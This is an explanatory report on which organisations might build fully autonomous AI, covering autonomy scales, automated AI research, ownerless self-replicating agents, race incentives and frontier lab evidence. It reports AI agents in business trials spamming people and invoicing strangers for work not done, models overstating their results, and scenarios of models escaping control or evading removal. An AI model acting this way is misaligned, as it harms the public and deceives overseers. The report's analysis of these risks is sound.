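# Who Is Likely to Build the First Fully Autonomous AI, and How Their Incentives Shape the Risks

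## What a fully autonomous AI would be

A fully autonomous AI decides its own steps and acts over long periods without human approval. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already sell systems that partly do this, and independent developers are experimenting with their own. How close any of these systems is to full autonomy depends on the definition, and people use the term in at least three ways.

An AI agent is usually built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then produce text and computer code. On its own, the model only responds to prompts. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a debit card, and lets it choose what to do next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within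 some environment.

### Autonomy comes in degrees

Engineers graded how independent machines were long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of a company's own agents, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and to the levels of self-driving for cars. For AI agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, which names each level after the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a user who asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

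| Level | The user's role | What the user still does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks, can take over the rest at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; can pause the agent but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions |
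| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log; holds an emergency off-switch and no other control |

The model and its tools are identical at all five levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can ask before every action, and a weak one with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised. To find an agent's level, they propose running it alone, then adding human help one level at a time until it passes a set success rate. The agent's level is the first one at which it passes.

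Other researchers define the top of the scale differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls, and call an agent fully autonomous once it can write and run new code beyond constraints set in advance. Read loosely, that definition covers coding agents many programmers now use. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. On one of the scales it covers, a system at the top level performs all tasks without oversight or control. Much of the disagreement about whether full autonomy has arrived comes from such differences in definition.

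### One business, three kinds of autonomy

Take a small company that sells scheduling software to restaurants, and hand it to an AI for a year.

In the mildest case, the AI is an unattended agent that finishes long tasks alone but still belongs to someone who can stop it. For example, it might run a company by fixing bugs, answering customers, setting prices and buying advertising. The owner registers the company, opens its bank account, pays for the model and tells the AI to grow the business. After that, the owner may do nothing except read the accounts, but can cancel the card or shut off the computer at any time. This is level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues.

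Small trials of this arrangement already exist. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent a working phone app, a computer, $350 and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. The agent earned nothing new in 24 hours. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up and run online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help, and that all fifteen lost money. Seventy-seven hours is very little time, and many human founders would also be losing money at that point. The trials are better evidence of what people still have to supply (the capital, the bank account and the goal) than of what an agent could do in a year.

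Now suppose the company's product is an AI model, and the year's work is to build the next version. An AI that can do this without human researchers is an automated AI researcher. It picks the experiments, writes the training code, reads the results and trains its own successor. People still pay for the chips and electricity, decide whether to release the new model, and can halt the work, though they may understand less and less of it.

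The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has named the milestones on either side of this point. At the Automated Coder milestone, the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Its researchers still have to judge which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. When AI matches the best humans at that as well, the company no longer needs its researchers. The blog Planned Obsolescence suggests a similar test for full automation, which is whether firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow technical progress by less than 25 percent.

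Top-expert-dominating AI goes further and is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it more precisely as a system that could fully automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the automated researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They say they published in a hurry, and they rely most heavily on a single outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is now progressing.

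In the third case, nobody owns the scheduling company. Its founder may have lost interest or died, and no person holds the passwords. Subscriptions pay for the servers and the model, and if a hosting firm closes the account, a copy starts up somewhere else. Most customers and hosting firms don't know what they are dealing with. This is an ownerless AI, one that pays for its own computing and that no person or company directs or can readily stop.

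*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a fully autonomous AI, which it calls a self-sovereign agent. It describes four stages. At the first, a sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it. At the second, the agent's expected revenue covers its costs, including the model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts, but whoever hosts it can still switch it off. At the third, it can copy itself, and it persists once new copies appear faster than anyone removes the old ones. At the fourth, it can also revise its own methods when platforms and markets change. According to the paper, the agent still pursues a goal that its developer wrote even at this last stage, but no one can change the goal or stop the agent any longer.

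The losses in the Andon Labs trial suggest that the second stage is still hard. Qu and colleagues also list reliability over long stretches of work and safe self-modification as unsolved problems. Having its own money would not be enough to make an AI fully autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)*, a survey, points out that an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet is no harder to shut down than one without, because the operators of its model and servers can still cut off its access.

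### Who could build each kind

These three differ in kind rather than degree. An automated AI researcher could still consult people every hour. An ownerless AI need not be brilliant, as long as it can pay its bills and evade attempts to remove it. Each kind is therefore likely to have different builders.

Almost any company or hobbyist can make an unattended agent by taking a model that somebody else trained, connecting tools to it and removing the approval steps. How long the agent can work before it goes wrong is the main limit, and that depends on the few organisations that train the strongest models.

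An automated AI researcher needs computing power on a scale that few can afford. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls computing power (chips, data centres and electricity) the main input of a leading AI company. In the AI Futures Project's model, improvements in automated coding help less and less because experiments still have to wait for chips. The group's formal test for an Automated Coder allows it 5 percent of the company's computing supply, so the milestone assumes a company with a very large supply. The candidates are therefore frontier developers (organisations that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached) and perhaps a state willing to spend as much.

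An ownerless AI might need only one willing person and a capable open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and change it. An agent that rents its model from Anthropic or OpenAI, by contrast, stops when the company closes the account. Qu and colleagues mention profit, experiment, ideology and malice as motives. They doubt that legal liability would deter everyone, since liability depends on finding an owner and there may be none. To address this problem, the legal paper *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) proposes giving an untraceable AI to the first party that gains access to it and takes custody, with bounties where the AI is doing harm.

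A frontier developer could also build an ownerless AI without meaning to, if its model escaped its control. Gan notes that more capable models are better able to escape.

### Whether to build one at all

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Each step up their scale of autonomy moves some decision from a person to the program, so a mistake that a person might have caught carries into the next action and grows. Actions that are each harmless can also combine into something harmful. Below the top level, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block contact with outsiders, for instance. An agent at the top level writes and runs new code, which can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee.

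To support this, they examined how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, security and truthfulness. Some benefits, such as efficiency, grow with autonomy, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security. At the highest level of autonomy, they found no clear benefit to weigh against the harms. They also cite a case from 1980, when computer systems wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error.

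All this is based on earlier research and product descriptions, not on a count of actual harms at each level. A later trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gives some idea of what such harms look like. Seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One sent so much email that the providers blocked it, and then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The experimenters voided the invoices at once. Another agent collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a web forum and spammed them. The trial had no comparison group working under supervision, so it does not show how much of the trouble came from autonomy and how much from a reckless instruction. Still, a person who had to approve each invoice would presumably have rejected the first one.

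Limited autonomy already brings most of the benefit, and people can supervise it, which is also the best reply to Mitchell and colleagues. Feng and colleagues reason that if capability and autonomy are separate, a developer can have a very strong agent that does nearly all the work but still asks before it spends money or contacts a stranger. They propose that an outside body issue certificates capping the level of autonomy at which an agent may run. They allow for full autonomy in a few settings, such as a sealed test environment or work so complex that human interference would make it worse.

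Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, since they too prefer agents that leave people some control. The reply counts against a broader version of their argument, which treats rising risk as a reason to hold back from agents in general. But the reply has two weak points. Nobody in this exchange has measured how much of the benefit remains at each level. Supervision can also become a formality, and Feng and colleagues themselves worry about users who approve everything without reading it and agents that learn to exploit this.

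Approval also takes time, so a company whose agents wait for a person will move more slowly than a rival whose agents do not. The decision to require approval then depends on competition as well as good design.

### Incentives, prizes and races

An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person choosing. The example of three bakers shows how sensible incentives can together produce a bad result.

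The three bakers rent adjoining shops in one wooden building, and all are about to open. The prize for opening first is customers who then stay out of habit. Each baker could wait two weeks for an electrician to check the wiring, or skip the check and open now. This is a race because finishing first brings a bigger reward and safety work slows the bakers down. Fire is a shared risk because a fire in any shop would burn down all three, so the baker who creates the danger bears only part of the harm.

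If each shop is worth $100,000 and each skipped check adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a fire that destroys all three, skipping costs a baker $3,000 in expected losses and costs the three together $9,000. Suppose skipping also brings the baker $5,000 of business, either won from the neighbours or kept from going to them. Each baker is then $2,000 better off by skipping, whatever the others do, so all three skip. None of them gains business from the others, and each now faces a 9 percent chance of losing everything.

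One careful baker makes little difference, giving up the $5,000 and still facing a 6 percent risk from next door. It helps much more if the landlord hands over no keys until the electrician has been, because everyone waits equally and nobody loses a place in the queue. A limit that binds every competitor at once is called a common rule. When AI developers slow down on purpose so that safety work can keep up, this is called pacing.

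A frontier developer may be seeking profit, market position, influence or security. Safety work directly slows it down, because safety research uses chips that could otherwise go to developing new capabilities or serving paying customers. As Gan describes it, each developer gains by finishing sooner but bears only part of the shared risk that its speed adds.

The comparison makes the AI case look better than it is in two ways. The bakers know roughly what bad wiring does, while estimates of the danger from advanced AI are matters of judgement and vary widely. And most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are not AI developers. Gan's calculations include only what the developers stand to lose, so a rule that suited all the developers perfectly could still leave everyone else with more risk than they would choose.

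## Who is closest to building one

Based on published evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic are closest to building an automated AI researcher. Google may be as close, but it has disclosed less about how it does its research. Almost anyone can build an unattended agent, so developers there are competing over whose model can work longest before it fails. Nobody has yet shown an ownerless AI that covers its own costs, and people who have never trained a model might build the first one.

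| Candidate | Unattended agent | Automated AI researcher | Ownerless AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sells agents and runs them in-house | Agents finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone; target of March 2028 | Only through escape or theft |
| Anthropic | Sells agents and runs them in-house | Claude leads about a quarter of research work and does none of it fully alone | Only through escape or theft |
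| Google | Sells agents and runs them in-house | Strong models and its own chips; fewer published figures | Only through escape or theft |
| xAI and Meta | Can build them on their own models | Plenty of chips, little public evidence of research automation | Escape, theft or a published model |
| Chinese developers | Supply models that anyone can run | Months behind, with fewer advanced chips | Could supply the model without meaning to |
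| States | Can buy or commission them | Would probably need to take over or fund a frontier developer | Little reason to want one |
| Individuals and small groups | Can build them now from other people's models | Cannot afford the chips | Likeliest builders, if an agent can earn its keep |

### How long an agent can work alone

The usual measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to relate a model's scores to what people can do.

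METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and times them. For most tasks, the difficulty is the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then gets six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time, t, rises:

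chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a))

METR fits a and b to each model's results. The time horizon is the t at which the chance is 50 percent, which is where b·log t equals a.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. The model has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

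The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks by November 2026. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. An earlier update (METR, 2026) reported a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

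The trend is more reliable than any single figure. In METR's previous set of tasks, only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift every company's models together, so it matters more for predicting dates than for ranking companies.

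Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

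METR's chart is a poor way to rank the companies. METR tests only some models, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record. The companies also keep stronger models for internal use. Evidence from inside the companies is a better guide to who is closest to building an automated AI researcher.

### OpenAI and Anthropic, from the inside

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as working under human supervision. The company could therefore meet this target without achieving full autonomy in the second sense, because it might still need human researchers'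 judgement.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was already using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. But high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

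*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of training-run checks but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model.

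The source of OpenAI's research ideas may be the most telling detail. Interviewees at the company credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, its coding agent, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained that the agents had poor research judgement. These are recollections from a few staff, and they are consistent with agents that have begun to contribute ideas but cannot reliably choose among them.

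Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Its model, Claude, then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

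By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. It did none of the tasks with full autonomy. Claude graded its own contribution, which is a weakness, although a bias in its own favor would not explain the finding of zero full autonomy.

OpenAI's 46 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company is ahead. OpenAI's figure is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's is an estimated share of all its research work. A company could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

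Only Anthropic has had an outside check. METR spent time inside the company and found, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the speed-up is hard to see in public models alone but becomes clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

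Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust. There was also no comparison group, such as a similar team working without AI, so METR had to rely on its own judgement about what caused the acceleration.

### Two reasons to doubt that either is close

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal records with forecasts built on METR's chart, using the length of task at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores puts this length at 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own work and 177 times the figure from Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

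Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's own 27-hour result is for 50 percent success. As Naam discusses, some of the tasks that employees hand over may also be impossible for anyone. But these objections don't explain the whole gap. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and real research tasks often have neither. METR also says that agents do worse on messier work. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less of it, so Naam cannot rule out that Anthropic is well ahead.

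Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

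One training method is a small sample, and most human researchers would presumably fail the same test. But an automated AI researcher has to at least sometimes do what the best human researchers do. The result fits OpenAI's description of agents that are good at running experiments but bad at choosing which to run.

### Google, xAI, Meta and the supply of chips

Google looks stronger on shared benchmarks than its thin record on research automation would suggest. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 the following March, and OpenAI's o3 reached 147.1 sixteen days later, though the error ranges for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlapped. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0 by November 2025, according to a different Epoch AI table. Because a lead on this index can disappear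 in sixteen days, it is weak evidence of which company will build the first fully autonomous AI.

Google also has more money and more control over its hardware than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its parent, Alphabet, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Amazon planned about $220 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Google designs its own AI chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing from other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. These totals are a rough guide to research capacity, because they include spending on data centres for ordinary cloud customers and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses.

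Chips matter more as AI does more of the research. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. In October its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. That covers only the agents, not the chips needed to run the experiments they propose.

The best argument for taking xAI and Meta seriously is their resources. In 2024, xAI, which became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, got a cluster of 100,000 chips running in Memphis within 122 days. Meta has spent heavily on data centres and researchers. Neither company has published anything comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's figures on research automation. METR measured xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, but it listed the later Grok 4.3 as a recent model for which it had no result. The updates METR recorded between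 March 2025 and May 2026 include no Meta model.

Both companies compete for customers and staff and would gain from showing progress, so their silence is some evidence, though not proof, that they are far behind. Either could catch up if the missing ingredient turns out to be chips. Catching up will be harder if the leaders are already using their own agents to speed up their research.

### Chinese developers and open-weight models

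The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. How far they trail the American frontier depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models, both open and closed, had trailed it by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch's capabilities index, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

The one close comparison of time horizons available gave a similar result. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking to its chart on the same day in November 2025. The OpenAI model had a horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. Kimi's was about 54 minutes, roughly the same as the best American models had in March. METR ran Kimi through an outside hosting company, which may have lowered its score.

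A seven-month lag now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. When the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the leaders can. If the leaders' horizon is 27 hours, the follower's would be about 7 hours. This assumes that both improve at the same pace and that the lag has held since January, and either assumption could be wrong.

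Chinese developers are therefore unlikely to build the first automated AI researcher. American export controls limit their access to the most advanced chips, and their lag behind American companies gives those companies' agents months to work on the next model. A method that needed fewer chips would considerably improve the Chinese developers' chances.

Developers that publish their models matter more for an AI with no owner. They cannot switch off the copies, and a small group can use a model about as capable as last year's best without anyone's permission. That group could build such an AI even if the developer does not want it to or know about it.

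### Governments

States are more likely to take over a company's project than to build the first fully autonomous AI from scratch. The leading researchers work for companies, as do most of the people who know how to run very large training projects.

The closest thing to an American state project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump ordered in November 2025. The Department of Energy is combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one system where AI models and agents can speed up research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to collaborate, with the government acting as a partner and customer. The project aims at scientific discovery and has no plan to have AI replace the companies' own researchers.

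In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up cannot protect its models from Chinese spies, and that a technology with such military power belongs under a government's chain of command.

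Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued against a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) because rival companies limit one another's power, and a merged project would remove that check. It would end the race among Western companies but might alarm China into racing harder. They were unsure whether security would improve, because one large project would attract more effort from spies.

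Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger on security than on speed. Moving thousands of researchers into a government programme would probably cause months of disruption, which would hurt most when progress is fastest. A takeover would also use largely the same people, chips and models, so it would change who owned the first automated AI researcher more than when it arrived. A government could get much of the same control with less disruption by regulating or funding a company that stayed private.

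The Chinese government could direct its own developers in a similar way. It would then have their talent and also their shortage of chips.

### Agents that pay their own way

Qu and colleagues describe the second stage toward an ownerless AI as an agent whose income covers its costs. The documented attempts fall short of this in different ways.

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and Anthropic provided the model. The agents that Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs tested in 2026 could work entirely online, but they too began with someone else's money and accounts.

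Truth Terminal came closer to having its own money. It is a chatbot with a social media account, created by the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and admirers later sent it cryptocurrency worth millions at its peak. The money came from gifts and speculation, and the bot sold almost nothing useful. Ayrey reviewed its posts and kept control of its funds.

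Nobody has yet built an agent that earns a steady income without a human sponsor. All of these agents relied on a person to provide starting money and open accounts, and on companies that could cut off the model or the server. An agent that runs a published model doesn't depend on a model provider, but it has to pay for its own hardware. It also has to earn that money with a weaker model than the ones its competitors rent.

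In its late 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated "rogue replication", in which AI systems get and keep the resources to run independently of people, as one of the two main dangers to test for. The other was the automation of AI research. A strong result on research tasks would not show that a model could earn enough money to keep itself running, or that it would try to.

Individuals and small groups therefore have the best chance of building an ownerless AI on purpose. Frontier developers have more capable models but strong commercial reasons to keep control of them. The trials suggest that the obstacle is getting the AI to earn enough to keep running, which should get easier as models become able to complete longer tasks.

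### Forecasts of who, and forecasts of when

Forecasters rarely name the company they expect to be first. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an automated research company, follows an invented firm called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. The betting site Polymarket regularly takes bets on "Which company has the best AI model?" at the end of a given month, but it has settled them by a public leaderboard on which users vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. A company could lead that leaderboard and still be far behind in automating research, so the odds are almost no help in predicting who will build an automated AI researcher, and even less help in predicting who will build an ownerless AI.

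Forecasts of when fully autonomous AI will arrive are far more common than forecasts of who will build it first, and some favor Anthropic because they are based on its data. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures. If the trend holds, Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 also relies on Anthropic's progress.

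METR examined Anthropic more closely than any other company, so forecasters know the most about its acceleration. Similar access to Google might produce a similar finding, so a forecast based on one company's data isn't good evidence that the company will be first.

Extending Anthropic's trend line has a second problem. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, but AI probably took over the easiest tasks first. The remaining tasks include deciding what to study and judging whether a surprising result is real. Progress on them could be much slower, or it could come quickly if the same training methods work for them too.

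### Whether being first matters

Building the first automated AI researcher matters most if it speeds up its owner's research. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and automation doubles the speed of research. In the three months before its rival also automates, the leader makes six months' worth of ordinary progress. The lead is still three months on the calendar, but the gap in capability has doubled. The gap keeps growing if each new model speeds up the next, but if the speed-up stops at double, the gap stays at six months' worth of ordinary progress and the rival can still compete.

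Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that being first would matter much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, because businesses and governments must reorganise before they can use AI well. They also do not assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. On this view, a company that arrives a few months early gets a better product and perhaps a large market share, while everyone else has time to adapt.

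They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work. METR's latest tests partly support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But the gap can change. METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

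Mowshowitz interprets the same period very differently. He says that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further. By simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, is less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that an unseen bottleneck could appear.

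In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two claims that are often conflated in this debate. Davidson argues that METR's findings strongly support the first, that AI will soon automate AI research. Davidson sees weaker support for the second, that progress will then keep accelerating even if the supply of chips stays the same. This would require better AI to supply much more research labour, that labour to produce much more research despite limited chips, and that research to produce better AI in turn.

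Davidson finds good evidence for the first step of this loop, but the second is the most doubtful. Anthropic has roughly doubled its speed without running out of chips for experiments, which counts against the view that chips would block any large gain. Chips could still become the limit later. Some improvements may also appear only in larger models, and more research labour cannot replace the hardware needed to train them.

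If chips do become the limit, the size of each company's data centres will matter more than which company gets there first, and Google or Meta could overtake an early leader. If chips don't become the limit, Kapoor and colleagues would still have a point, because an AI that doubles the speed of research in a laboratory does not make a hospital change its records system twice as fast. But their argument is about how quickly society feels the effects. It is less reassuring about what an automated AI researcher might do inside the company that owns it, where the developer can put each new model to work the same day.

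## What each developer gains by being first, and who can restrain it

Every leading developer expects to gain money or influence from being first, but they differ in who could make them stop. Meta and xAI each have a founder who can make the final decision, and two founders together hold most of the votes at Google's parent company. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a separate body power over the board to protect a public mission, but that power is largely untested.

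| Developer | Main owners | What pays for its AI | Who can overrule its leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders, founders, staff and business partners | Sales of Claude and investors' money | A trust that picks four of seven directors |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff | Sales of ChatGPT and other products, and investors' money | The foundation, which can replace every director |
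| Google | Alphabet's shareholders | Mostly advertising profits | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes |
| Meta | Public shareholders | Advertising profits | No shareholder can outvote Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX and its investors | No shareholder can outvote Elon Musk |
| DeepSeek | Mainly its founder, Liang Wenfeng | At first, profits from Liang's hedge fund | The Chinese government |
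| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Online shopping and cloud computing | Its board and the Chinese government |

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and American law required it to disclose its finances beforehand. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than long-term supply. But the quarter also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

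The existing business therefore roughly pays for itself, and the pressure comes from what Anthropic has agreed to buy. Its future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

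The company owes most of this money whether or not it has anything new to sell. If it paid in equal installments over ten years, for example, it would owe about $90 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $68 billion, which would not cover those payments even if Anthropic had no other costs. But one more quarter of growth at the latest rate, 47 percent, would raise annualized revenue to about $100 billion. Anthropic can afford the plan if its revenue keeps growing, but the payments could ruin the company if growth stops.

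Anthropic can't keep increasing its revenue by selling the same model, because rivals release better ones, customers switch and prices fall. Price cuts and discounts had already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A stronger model lets the company hold its prices and sell to customers whose work the old model couldn't do. If Anthropic delays that model six months for safety testing, it loses the extra sales and still pays for the data centres.

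Even so, the commitments don't force Anthropic to make any particular release. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic (2026) reported that its share sale added about $91.6 billion from the public and $26 billion from seven business partners, before fees. With that much money, the company could survive a delay of several months, and it could use the spare chips for safety research or rent them out. But all of this money covers less than a third of the commitments, so Anthropic could afford a pause much more easily than an end to its growth.

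The seven partners are AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They all make chips or rent out computing power, so they stand to earn more when AI companies buy more. Google is also a direct rival. The partners' shares carry no votes in ordinary matters, so their influence comes mainly from supply contracts.

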